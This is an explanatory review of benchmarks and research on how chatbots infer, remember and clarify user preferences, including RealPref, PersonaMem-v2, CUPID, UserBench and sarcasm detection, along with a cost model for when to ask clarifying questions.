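The three additional preferences per user are even harder to infer, because no conversation expresses them. Guo and colleagues call them generalised preferences. In one example, the user refuses classic fine dining, prefers quirky hotels to large chains and enjoys unconventional make-up. GPT-4.1 inferred that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent films.

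The models did worse on the generalised preferences than on the original ones. A one-sentence reminder to recall the user's preferences helped. With the reminder, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B scored higher on the generalised preferences than they had on the original ones without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but still scored lower than they had on the original preferences without the reminder.

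A low score here may not be a failure. Someone with adventurous taste in hotels can still love blockbusters, so a model that recommends one hasn't ignored anything she said. Guo and colleagues checked by hand that each generalised preference followed reasonably from the others, and their rules forbid stereotypes and leaps between unrelated areas of life. But restaurants and hotels seem only loosely related to film, and a model that is sensibly cautious about such inferences would score lower.

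### Details from unrelated tasks

PersonaMem-v2, the test by Jiang and colleagues, focuses on details that users let slip while asking for something else. It has 1,000 fictional users with more than 20,000 preferences between them. GPT-5 turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns in which the user wants help with a task such as an email, a translation or a medical question. Each user's conversations form a history of up to 32,000 tokens. Some users change their minds or ask the chatbot to forget something.

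The user then asks a question with four generally reasonable answers, only one of which suits this user. Models also answer the same questions in their own words, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge these responses.

GPT-5 also screened the questions, discarding any that a model could answer without the history, any where the option marked correct didn't reflect the user's preference, and any where a wrong option did. Only about 30% passed this screening and a formatting check. The final benchmark has 5,000 questions.

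Jiang and colleagues tested only OpenAI models. In their summary, the frontier models of the time are 37 to 48% accurate, but in their more detailed results the GPT-5 models score 40 to 55%. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. The breakdown below combines all the models they tested.

| Kind of preference | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of the user | 48.9 ± 5.7 |
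| Neutral | 41.6 ± 3.3 |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0 ± 5.0 |
| Stable | 40.1 ± 2.7 |
| Changes over time | 35.4 ± 10.5 |
| The user's own | 42.1 ± 4.9 |
| Someone else's | 17.5 ± 11.7 |

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a preference was stereotypical by showing it to GPT-5 on its own and asking what sort of person would hold it. They counted the preference as stereotypical if the guess was close to the fictional user, and as anti-stereotypical if the guess was nearly the opposite.

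The 16-point gap between the two suggests that the models partly guessed from who the user seemed to be, which is the prior in Bayes' rule. The screening doesn't prevent this, because it removes questions that a model can answer without the history, but the history also reveals things like the user's job and background. A model can pick the typical answer for such a person without understanding the remark that contains the preference. The 48.9% therefore probably overstates how often the models inferred a stereotypical preference from the evidence for it.

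Models had the most trouble with preference ownership. Users sometimes paste in a message that another person wrote, or invent an example to test the chatbot, and the model has to avoid treating the contents as facts about the user. The score of 17.5% is below the 25% expected from guessing on multiple choice. A model that tended to choose the answer matching the other person's preference would get a score like that, but the margin of error includes 25%, so the models may have been guessing. Either way, this is a serious weakness for a system that learns about people from emails they ask it to edit.

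The margins for stable and changing preferences overlap heavily, so the evidence that models struggle with changes of mind is weaker.

The figure of 37 to 48% comes from 2025 models and is best read as a record of that year, because frontier models have improved a good deal since then. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) still compares its system, which uses a small Qwen3-4B model, with the original results for the GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 families. *HabitusMem* (2026) uses PersonaMem-v2 to compare compact memory systems.

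Some newer models have scored much higher on a different test of preference memory. In *PERMA* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 answered 88% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, GLM-5 81% and MiniMax-M2.5 80%, each with about 34,000 tokens of context. These scores aren't comparable with those on PersonaMem-v2, because the questions and conversations are different, but they suggest that a history this long needn't be an obstacle in itself.

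### Finding a clue, understanding it and using it

A model that gives the wrong answer may have missed the clue or misunderstood it. Jiang and colleagues argue that misunderstanding is the main problem. They compared the 32,000-token histories with 128,000-token versions that add irrelevant conversations about debugging code and solving maths problems. Models were not significantly more accurate on the shorter histories. The models that did best, including GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, were also those with strong reasoning abilities.

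The RealPref results suggest that finding the clue matters more than this. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini got significantly worse each time the history grew, from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000. They got worse again when Guo and colleagues kept the length at 142,000 tokens but put most of the unrelated conversation after the user's remarks, so the distance between clue and question matters as well as the total length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also got worse with each increase in length, but moving the unrelated conversation did not significantly affect its performance.

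The same hints were easy to understand in isolation. Given only the relevant dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 97% of true-or-false questions correctly for stylistic expression and 95% for experience feedback. Human testers did about as well on a multiple-choice version. When the experience feedback was part of a 37,000-token history, GPT-5 mini answered 82% of a sample of the true-or-false questions correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

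Both studies tested GPT-5 mini, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Differences in the irrelevant material might explain it. A model can easily filter out code and maths when searching for personal details, whereas the unrelated conversations in RealPref include small talk and everyday questions.

Even the shorter histories in PersonaMem-v2 contain many preferences. A model could have trouble finding the right one, and removing the maths wouldn't help with that. The finding by Jiang and colleagues is therefore good evidence that length alone wasn't the main problem on their test, but it doesn't show that the models found the relevant remarks and misread them.

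A model can also find and understand a clue without using it. Guo and colleagues tested this by adding a reminder of about 35 tokens, the same kind that helped with generalised preferences, to a prompt of 147,000 tokens. For GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, the reminder improved the answers about as much as RAG or three worked examples did.

The reminder contains no information about the user. If it improves an answer, the model must already have been able to find and understand the clue, so its score without the reminder understates how well it can infer preferences. However, with 247,000 tokens, RAG helped the two GPT-5 models more than the reminder did, which suggests that finding the clue had become harder than understanding it.

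*Know It, Act on It* (2026) tests separately whether models can state a user's preference and whether they apply it. Models get direct questions about a preference, such as what style of multi-course dining the user enjoys, and situations where that preference should affect the answer. Each preference comes in explicit, incidental and inferential versions. Without any memory of the user, all four models tested scored below 3% on the direct questions, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model recovered the preference from the conversation.

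### Learning to read clues and remember them

Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to infer preferences from these conversations. They first had it imitate good answers for 300 steps, then switched to reinforcement learning. The model generated eight answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

About 80% of the training questions were multiple choice, which a program can mark reliably. The other 20% were open-ended, and GPT-5-Chat scored the answers. Compared with training on the mixture, training only on multiple choice lowered open-ended performance by 13.1%. Training only on open-ended questions lowered performance on both kinds, by 18.2% on multiple choice and 3.7% on open-ended questions. Jiang and colleagues think this is because GPT-5-Chat's scores are a less stable training signal.

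One version of the model reads the whole history before it answers. Another relies on the chunk-by-chunk memory instead. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, whole history | 45.6 | 46.2 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, whole history | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, memory only | 55.2 | 60.7 |

The small model's win over GPT-5-Chat is impressive, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The training and test users were different, but GPT-5 wrote both sets through the same pipeline. The small model could therefore learn how GPT-5 tends to hide a preference in an email, while GPT-5-Chat had no practice on the task. The small model also trained on rewards from the same judge that later marked its open-ended answers. The results show that practice helps a great deal on this test, but it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to real users.

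The memory version saves a lot of reading once the memory exists, because each new question requires about 2,000 tokens instead of 32,000. The model still has to read the entire history once to write the memory. It does this in eight steps of at most 5,000 tokens each. Writing out the later steps of the update rule, M_i = f(C_i, M_{i−1}), shows what the final answer can depend on:

M_8 = f(C_8, f(C_7, f(C_6, f(C_5, f(C_4, M_3)))))

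answer = f(M_8, question)

The third chunk, C_3, doesn't appear in these formulas, so it can affect the answer only through M_3. If M_3 omits or misrepresents a remark, the model can correct the mistake only if a later chunk contains new evidence.

Losing details from memory is a particular problem for preferences that emerge gradually. The model may not record that a user gets bored at the gym, because the detail can seem unimportant until the same user later enjoys a flash mob. If a preference depends on three remarks in different chunks, and each independently has an 80% chance of staying in memory until the end, all three survive only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

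A misreading can do more harm than an omission, because the model uses its existing memory to interpret each new chunk. Suppose it has recorded that the user wants a gym routine. When the user then describes the flash mob, the model may treat it as a one-off. The user's dislike of gym routines would be much easier to recognize from their first message, which mentions never having stuck with one for long, but the model no longer has that message.

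The wording of the memory can also hide how uncertain an inference was. One entry in a sample from Jiang and colleagues begins, "You have expressed a preference for outdoor activities in the spring". Users in PersonaMem-v2 seldom state their preferences outright, so the model probably inferred this one and recorded it as something the user had said. The entry doesn't include a confidence level or identify the conversation behind it, so a model that relies on it later has no information about how strong the evidence was.

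Training discourages these mistakes only indirectly. The reward depends on the answer to the final question, and all eight memory updates share it. If the question is about dinner, a false entry about the gym doesn't lower the reward, and the update that created the entry is still rewarded when the dinner suggestion is right.

Despite these drawbacks, the memory version outperformed the version that read the whole history by 1.4 points on multiple choice and 4.7 on open-ended questions. One possible reason is that the model interprets each remark with only a short stretch of conversation to read, instead of searching for it among 32,000 tokens when the question arrives. Keeping the user's original sentence next to each interpretation might preserve that advantage and still let the model check its interpretation later, though the quotations would take up some of the 2,000 tokens.

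## Ambiguous statements and when to ask

Every hint in RealPref and PersonaMem-v2 has one right answer, but outside a test, a remark may fit several preferences about equally well. The chatbot can then guess, or it can take some of the user's time to ask.

### Four things a remark can leave open

Suppose a user is writing a speech for a friend's wedding with a chatbot's help. Their remarks could be ambiguous in four ways:

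1. What they prefer: "Could you make it lighter?" might be a request for a shorter speech, a funnier one or a less sentimental one.
2. How strongly they prefer it: "I'm not really a joke person" might rule out jokes entirely, or leave room for one good one.
3. In which contexts: "Nothing too personal with this crowd" covers the wedding, but the user may or may not want the same restraint in a colleague's retirement speech.
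4. Whose preference it is: the user pastes in an email from the groom, who wants no stories from university.

Hypothetical prompts leave it unclear whether users are describing themselves. "Suppose I were terrified of public speaking. What would you change?" could be idle curiosity, a test of the chatbot or an embarrassed admission. In PersonaMem-v2, models had trouble telling whether a preference was the user's own.

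The chatbot doesn't have to resolve all four at once. It has to decide what "lighter" means before it can revise the speech. But the strength of the user's dislike of jokes matters only if something conflicts with it, such as the groom's wish to be teased. Context and ownership often make no difference to the current answer. For example, the speech should leave out university whether the wish is the groom's or the user's. They start to matter when the chatbot saves something to its memory.

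### Preferences that belong to a context

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can work out which preference applies in which context. In one example, a researcher uses a chatbot to revise papers. The researcher wants to focus on classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen, because the two have disagreed about this before, but on computational methods when the co-author is Dr. Park, who is keen on them. If the chatbot stored only "prefers classical methods", it would emphasize the wrong methods in the papers with Dr. Park.

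CUPID has 756 interaction histories. Each contains eight earlier conversations, about 8,200 tokens in total, followed by a new request. The simulated user opens every conversation by naming the context, such as a person, place or tool, but reveals the preference only by criticising the chatbot's answers until one is satisfactory. The histories come in three types, with 252 of each:

- In consistent histories, at least one earlier conversation has the same context and preference as the new request.
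- Contrastive histories add a different context in which the user wants the opposite.
- In changing histories, the user used to want the opposite in the same context.

The model has to state the preference that applies to the new request and write a response that satisfies it. To score the stated preference, GPT-4o breaks it and the true preference into checklists and compares them. Precision is the share of the model's items that belong to the true preference, and recall is the share of the true items that the model included. The table shows F1, which combines the two, as a percentage. For the last column, the model received only the earlier conversations that shared the preference.

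| Model | All | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | Relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.8 | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 49.2 | 48.3 | 46.4 | 52.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.6 | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. It found 64.6% of what the user wanted (recall), but just 49.1% of what it attributed to the user was correct (precision).

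Scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points when the model saw only the right conversations, so much of the difficulty lay in choosing them. Kim and colleagues also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% drew on the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B made that mistake in 40% of its worst answers. In another 50% of them, it inferred only what the new request already contained or what common sense would suggest.

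Most models did best on the histories in which the user's preferences changed, although these should be harder. Kim and colleagues think this is because models favour the most recent conversations, which usually contain the current preference, so the result is poor evidence that models detect when a preference changes. The same bias would lead a model to apply the wrong preferences if its user had just finished a paper with Dr. Park and was returning to one with Dr. Chen.

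DeepSeek-R1 did best in the second task, averaging 7.68 out of 10. When Kim and colleagues supplied the true preference, seven of the ten models scored above 9. Most models could therefore easily apply a preference they were given, unlike Gemma in the flight experiments.

CUPID simplifies the problem by having one factor determine the user's preference in each conversation and having the user name that factor. A real user might mention a co-author, a deadline and a journal in the same message. But the test is harder than a real chat in one respect, because the models had to answer from the history alone. They couldn't ask about Dr. Chen's paper, though a single question might have shown what the user wanted.

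### What an early guess costs

When a model guesses what an ambiguous statement means, the guess may be wrong, and it can also distort what the model learns afterwards.

Suppose the chatbot thinks "lighter" most likely means shorter. The user then adds, "The part about her grandmother can go." With illustrative rates for how often each kind of user would say this, Bayes' rule gives:

| Meaning of "lighter" | Probability before | Rate of the second remark | Probability after |
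|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 0.50 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Funnier | 0.30 | 10% | 0.12 |
| Less sentimental | 0.20 | 60% | 0.48 |

The least likely interpretation is now the most likely. A chatbot that had already decided that the user wanted a shorter speech would probably miss this, because cutting the part about the grandmother does shorten the speech, so the remark seems to confirm its interpretation.

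An early guess also affects which questions a model asks. In one example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, a simulated user who avoids spicy food wants restaurant recommendations for Mumbai. GPT-4o mini asked about cuisines, then the type of venue, then dietary restrictions, so it learned that the user avoids spicy food from its third question. Qwen2.5-7B also started with cuisines, but after hearing that the user was interested in Indian food, it asked about regions of India, dishes from the region the user chose, and festivals before asking about dietary restrictions in its fifth question. Each question followed sensibly from the previous answer, but the model asked for details about one topic before covering the others.

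### Keeping several readings open

A chatbot that is unsure what the user means can keep several readings open, ask, or act on the likeliest reading and say so.

*NUANCED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applied the first approach to restaurant recommendations. Most such systems at the time expected customers to choose from fixed values, such as "full bar" or "beer and wine", but *NUANCED* gives each value a probability. In one example, a customer really wants a gin and tonic or a Riesling, but could also have a tonic water. The label assigns 0.7 to a full bar, 0.2 to a restaurant with beer and wine, and 0.1 to one without alcohol.

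The collection has 5,100 dialogues with 25,757 customer messages. Chen and colleagues first calculated the probabilities by sampling restaurants from a customer's visiting history and averaging their features. For example, one restaurant with a full bar and one with beer and wine would give each value a probability of 0.5. Professional linguists then wrote messages to match, without naming the features in about 85% of them. A customer who wants casual dress, for instance, might say they don't want to be among people wearing ties.

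For comparison, Chen and colleagues made a version with yes/no labels, counting any probability above 10% as a yes. Annotators thought the probabilities captured fine-grained preferences better in 54.7% of cases and the yes/no labels did in 16.7%, with the rest tied. This isn't surprising, since the yes/no labels are the same data with detail removed.

Removing that detail made predictions less accurate. BERT, an early language model, predicted the probabilities with an average error of 0.14 after training on them. When it trained on the yes/no labels instead, the error was 0.41 if each yes counted as certain and 0.22 if it counted as 0.5. Part of this gap is inevitable, because the first version trained on the same kind of label that the test uses. But the gap still shows how far off a system can be when it treats every plausible preference as definite.

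These probabilities can be a poor guide to whether to ask a question. A 0.5 for each kind of bar could mean that the customer likes both, or that the customer wants one and hasn't made clear which. The difference may not matter much when recommending a restaurant, but only the second customer has anything to clarify.

A chatbot today can record in words that a request has more than one possible meaning. It could save the note "asked for a lighter speech; probably shorter, possibly less sentimental" to its memory, so the uncertainty is preserved for later. It could also write two versions of the opening paragraph and let the user pick.

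### A rule for asking or acting

Keeping readings open postpones the decision, but at some point the chatbot has to write the speech. A simple rule is to ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess exceeds the cost of the question:

P(wrong) × L > c

P(wrong) is the probability that the most likely reading is wrong, L is the loss from that mistake, and c is the burden of asking. Suppose L and c are measured in minutes of the user's time, and that reading and answering a question takes half a minute.

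| Task | P(wrong) | L | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the speech | 0.50 | 4 | 2.0 | Ask |
| Rewrite the speech after clearer hints | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | Act |
| Rewrite one sentence | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Act |
| Order printed copies for the guests | 0.05 | 60 | 3.0 | Ask |

For the full rewrite, the break-even point is a 12.5% chance of being wrong (0.5 ÷ 4), so the chatbot should ask unless it is at least 87.5% sure what the user means. For the single sentence, it should never ask, even if it has no idea what the user means, because a wrong sentence is less trouble than a question.

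This version of the rule assumes that the question will resolve the ambiguity, but many questions don't. If q is the chance that a question gets a useful answer, the condition for asking becomes q × P(wrong) × L > c. In the first row of the table, q has to be above 25%. A model that asks vague questions should therefore ask less often and guess more.

The rule also assumes that the chatbot would otherwise act on the most likely reading, which isn't always the best policy. Suppose a user says "I'm not really a joke person", and there is a 70% chance that one good joke would be fine and a 30% chance that the user wants none. An unwanted joke is as bad for the user as losing two minutes, while leaving out a joke they would have accepted is as bad as losing 0.2 minutes. The expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes with the joke and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 minutes without it. Under the simple rule, the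 chatbot would ask, because 0.6 is more than the 0.5 minutes lost by asking. But it can just leave out the joke. In general, the chatbot should find the answer with the lowest expected loss across all the readings, and ask only if that loss is greater than the loss from asking.

The third response, acting and stating the assumption, reduces L. If the new draft begins with "I've taken 'lighter' to mean shorter", a user who wanted it funnier can stop reading there. Suppose that cuts the time lost to a mistake from four minutes to 45 seconds. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 minutes, which is less than the time a question takes. Stating the assumption helps less when the action is hard to undo, as with the printed copies, because it doesn't recover the money spent on them.

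All of this depends on the chatbot estimating P(wrong) reasonably well, because the rule can't prevent a misreading that the chatbot is confident in. The literal reader of "Oh great, another bulleted list" was 95% sure that the user liked lists, so it would have little reason to ask.

### Guidance from Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have published policies on how their models should handle ambiguous requests. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, released in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It calls for interpreting requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for better flow in their essay probably doesn't want the content changed, so a thorough rewrite would be too liberal.

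Anthropic also wants Claude to respect implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked about their goals, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. But it warns Claude against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and tells it to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

The guidance doesn't define genuine ambiguity, but the examples suggest that two possible readings aren't enough. The request for a word has at least two readings, but a short list satisfies both. Lightly editing the essay and leaving out the joke are both safer choices because the user can always ask for more.

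According to another passage, Claude should treat instructions in an email that a user shares as information, not as commands. The passage doesn't address preferences, but if Claude applied the same distinction to them, it would keep the dislike of university stories out of the user's profile, because that preference is the groom's.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version gives the example of a user comparing job offers. The model may use priorities that the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states these assumptions and lets the user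 correct them. This is the third response, in which the model acts on the most likely reading and tells the user it has done so.

OpenAI has also removed most of its detailed instructions on style. According to Infobae, OpenAI reasoned that style should suit the individual user, and that the user's feedback and context show what suits them. However, while users can ask a model to take a particular perspective, the model shouldn't infer that they want one merely from a guess about what they would like to hear. A wrong guess about this is more serious than one about bullets, because it could give users a slanted account they didn't ask for.

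An earlier version of the Spec addressed clarifying questions more directly. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) lists a guideline to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which doesn't specify when asking is appropriate. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The job example may be one of the easy ones, since few people would object to a chatbot remembering that they want predictable hours.

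Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described, so these documents are evidence of what developers want and not of what chatbots do.

### Whether models ask useful questions

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) tested this with simulated travellers. GPT-4o plays a traveller who names a trip and says what to book, such as a flight and a hotel, but doesn't mention any preferences. The model being tested has up to 20 turns, and in each one it can search a database, message the traveller or recommend an option.

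If the model asks about something relevant, the traveller hints at a preference. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is always packed. If the model goes too long without making progress, the traveller volunteers a hint. The model scores 1 for choosing the best option, 0.8 for one that suits the traveller but isn't the best, and 0 for anything else.

The table gives results for some of the models on the 471 test cases when they could recommend only one option for each part of the trip. A message counts as useful if it successfully probes one of the traveller's actual preferences.

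| Model | Useful messages (%) | Preferences learned by asking (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 24.1 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 23.9 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.6 | 18.9 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 13.1 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.1 | 11.2 | 0.13 |

So most of the questions weren't useful, and even the best model learned only about a quarter of the preferences by asking. In the wedding example, a question was worth asking only if it had more than a 25% chance of a useful answer. Several of these models are close to that threshold, and Llama 3.3 70B is well below it.

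The models went wrong in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked good questions but too few of them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned more from hints the traveller volunteered (17.7%) than from its own questions (11.2%). Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most but didn't score highest, so it seems to have had some trouble using what it learned.

Qian and colleagues also let the models recommend several options for each part of the trip, and scored only the best one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, although the share of preferences it uncovered, including those the traveller volunteered, fell from 27% to 15%. Offering several options can evidently make up for not knowing what someone wants. But the test didn't penalize longer lists, which a real traveller would have to read.

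Models did better at least some of the time in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, where simulated users have up to three hidden preferences. In the question-answering task, the model asks one question per turn for up to ten turns. After each reply, it writes an answer for an LLM judge to assess. The conversation ends successfully once an answer satisfies every preference.

The summary of the results gives success rates from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of preferences, but the detailed results include even lower rates. With three preferences to find, all four models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but only 20 to 50% of the time on shopping. This may be because medical questions have an obvious checklist (allergies, medication, existing conditions), while a shopper could care about almost anything.

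The four were small models, including GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B, so greater capability probably doesn't explain why they did better than the models in UserBench. Their test is easier because its users state a preference plainly once a model asks about it, and the model gets up to ten attempts at an answer. The model also has to ask something every turn, so the results measure how well it chooses questions but not how well it chooses when to ask them.

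In the question-answering task, the model's most common errors were to discover a preference and neglect it later in the conversation, or to apply it only partly in the answer. Answering a question takes effort even when the model then ignores the reply, and a user who has just told the model that they avoid spicy food has more reason to be annoyed by a spicy recommendation than a user it never asked.

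### The burden on users

One objection to clarifying questions is that people use chatbots to save effort, and someone who wants a summary may not want to answer several questions first.

The number of turns models needed gives this objection some weight. In the summarization task of the same benchmark, GPT-4o mini took an average of 3.8 turns on news articles and 6.5 on patents, counting each failure as ten turns. At half a minute per question, 6.5 questions take more than three minutes, nearly as long as the four minutes that a bad draft of the speech would waste. Later questions are also usually less useful, because there is less left to find out. UserBench supports the objection too, because giving models more turns didn't consistently improve their scores, and longer conversations often became repetitive or drifted off topic.

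Qian and colleagues found that models rarely asked too many questions and much more often guessed early. They think this matches the experience of getting a helpful-looking answer, feeling misunderstood and having to rewrite the prompt. They suggest training models with a reward for each preference they uncover and a reward for a correct answer that shrinks the later it comes.

Neither test measures the burden of answering questions. The simulated users answer every question and never give up, so the half-minute assumed in the examples above could greatly understate the burden on someone in a hurry. Models from 2025 apparently asked these simulated users too few questions, but that doesn't establish how many questions real people would tolerate.

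Showing a draft with each question may be a better use of the user's time. In a variation on the summarization task, the model presented a summary every turn, and the user could answer the question or comment on the summary. GPT-4o mini's success rate on patents rose from 64% to 100%, and its average number of turns fell from 6.5 to 4.6. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate on Wikipedia articles rose from 67% to 80%, but it took slightly more turns.

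Users often find it easier to object to a draft than to describe a preference in the abstract, and a user who wanted a funnier speech will quickly notice that the new one is shorter but not funnier. However, the benchmark's simulated users stated their preferences directly when they commented, and they were willing to read a new summary every turn. The benchmark paper expresses doubt that real users would stay so engaged. A user who reacts to a draft with a sigh or a joke gives the model another ambiguous remark to interpret.

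## Sarcasm and irony

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and the answer contains so many warnings that the user replies, "Lovely, a fourth disclaimer." To infer a preference from this, a model has to take four steps:

1. Notice a mismatch between the words and the situation. People seldom enjoy disclaimers, so "lovely" is an odd word for the fourth one.
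2. Judge whether the user intended the mismatch.
3. Find the target, meaning whatever the user is criticising.
4. Recover the preference, including its strength and scope.

The second step matters because people also create mismatches by accident. A user who writes "Great summary!" about a summary with a serious mistake probably hasn't noticed the mistake. The third step is easy when the chatbot wrote the disclaimers. If the user had pasted in a letter from an insurance company and asked what it meant, the target would be the insurer, and the remark would be much weaker evidence of how the user wants the chatbot to write.

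### Why reversing the words isn't enough

A tempting shortcut is to detect the sarcasm and swap the positive word for its opposite. That turns the remark into "Awful, a fourth disclaimer", which gets the user's attitude right. But the new sentence is still an indirect complaint, and it fits several preferences:

| What the user may want | What the next answer should contain |
|---|---|
| No disclaimers | No warnings |
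| Fewer disclaimers | One short warning |
| No repetition | A warning only if a new risk comes up |
| Specific warnings instead of generic ones | What these two medicines do in combination |
| A straight answer | "Yes" or "no" first, with any warnings after it |

Each of these could be a mild preference or a firm rule, and could apply to this conversation, to all medical questions or to everything. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 candidates. Recognizing the sarcasm eliminates none of them, because it only rules out that the user enjoyed the disclaimer. But the user means the word "fourth" literally, which suggests that the number or the repetition is the problem and makes the second and third rows more likely than the first.

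Irony can also work the other way round, as criticism that the user means as praise. Someone who has received a clear plan for doing their tax return might write, "This is terrible. Now I have no excuse." A model that takes this literally, or that recognises the irony but has learned to treat all irony as a complaint, will apologise and rewrite a plan the user liked. Reversing the literal meaning gives the right verdict here, but it doesn't show whether the user liked the plan's length, order or tone.

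Research on sarcasm mostly leaves out praise phrased as criticism. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) describes sarcasm as a remark that sounds positive but conveys something negative or critical. *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes seven types, none of which is praise phrased as criticism. People can recognise it in simple cases, as Kao and Goodman's participants did with "The weather is terrible" on a sunny day, but a chatbot has no comparable way to check whether its tax plan was good. Most users who call an answer terrible presumably mean it, so the chatbot needs a further clue, such as "no excuse", before it treats the remark as a compliment.

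### Detecting sarcasm in writing

Many models now recognise nearly all the sarcasm in at least one test. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) compares how well dozens of models label posts, including a set of hard sarcastic ones. The table shows the share of hard sarcastic posts that some of the models recognised, and their macro-F1 on the core set of posts. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

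| Model | Hard sarcasm recognised (%) | Macro-F1 on core posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 0.992 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100.0 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.0 | 0.990 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 86.2 | 0.918 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.6 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.6 | 0.717 |

The top models also did well on the core posts, so they evidently weren't just calling every post sarcastic, which would have caught all the sarcasm.

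Among small models, GPT-5 Nano missed almost all the hard sarcasm, while Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, which is older and cheaper to run, recognised most of it. Developers often use small models for background work, so the main chat model might understand the joke about disclaimers while a smaller model writes "appreciates thorough disclaimers" in the user's profile or labels the remark as praise in training data.

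Scores are much lower on some other collections. Inoshita and Mizuno tested a system called WM-SAR on posts from political discussion forums (IAC-V1 and IAC-V2) and on tweets (SemEval-2018). WM-SAR makes the first two steps explicit by giving each part of the judgement to a separate call to a language model:

- One call rates how positive the literal words are, from −1 to 1. This is M.
- Another imagines a situation in which somebody might have written the text.
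- A third rates how positively people would normally regard that situation, also from −1 to 1. This is E.
- A fourth rates from 0 to 1 how well the text fits a sarcastic intention. This is T.

The system then calculates the mismatch:

D = M − E

For "Lovely, a fourth disclaimer", M might be 0.7 and E −0.4, so D would be 1.1 and the two ratings would have opposite signs. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, estimates the probability that the text is sarcastic from the size of D, whether the signs differ, and T. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

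| System | IAC-V1 | IAC-V2 | SemEval-2018 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on each collection | 65.5 | 79.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked directly | 72.5 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to look for contradictions step by step | 68.5 | 77.6 | 69.3 | 71.8 |
| WM-SAR, using GPT-4.1 mini | 74.5 | 79.1 | 71.4 | 75.0 |

WM-SAR came first or joint first on every collection, but by small margins. The scores on IAC-V1 are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 200 posts. If so, its two-point lead over GPT-4.1 mini is a difference of four posts. WM-SAR also took 7.7 seconds per text instead of 0.9.

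Accuracy fell most when Inoshita and Mizuno removed T, the rating of intention, from WM-SAR. Without T, the mismatch between M and E was a poor guide to sarcasm. The signs of M and E differed for 24.5% of the texts that WM-SAR classified correctly and for 28.6% of those it got wrong. Exaggeration, humour and deception can also produce a mismatch.

WM-SAR fails when the words, the norms and the intention all look sincere. One sarcastic post in the test reads, "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." The system rated both the words and the situation at 0.8, so the difference between them, D, was zero. It rated sarcastic intention at only 0.1 and classified the post as sincere.

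This happened because WM-SAR's only input is the text. It has to infer the situation from the words, and from words of praise it inferred a situation that deserved praise, which removed the mismatch it was supposed to detect. A chatbot has an advantage because the four disclaimers are in its context. It loses that advantage when the target of the sarcasm is outside the conversation. If a user says "My landlord is a truly charming man", the chatbot has no more information about the landlord than WM-SAR had about the publication.

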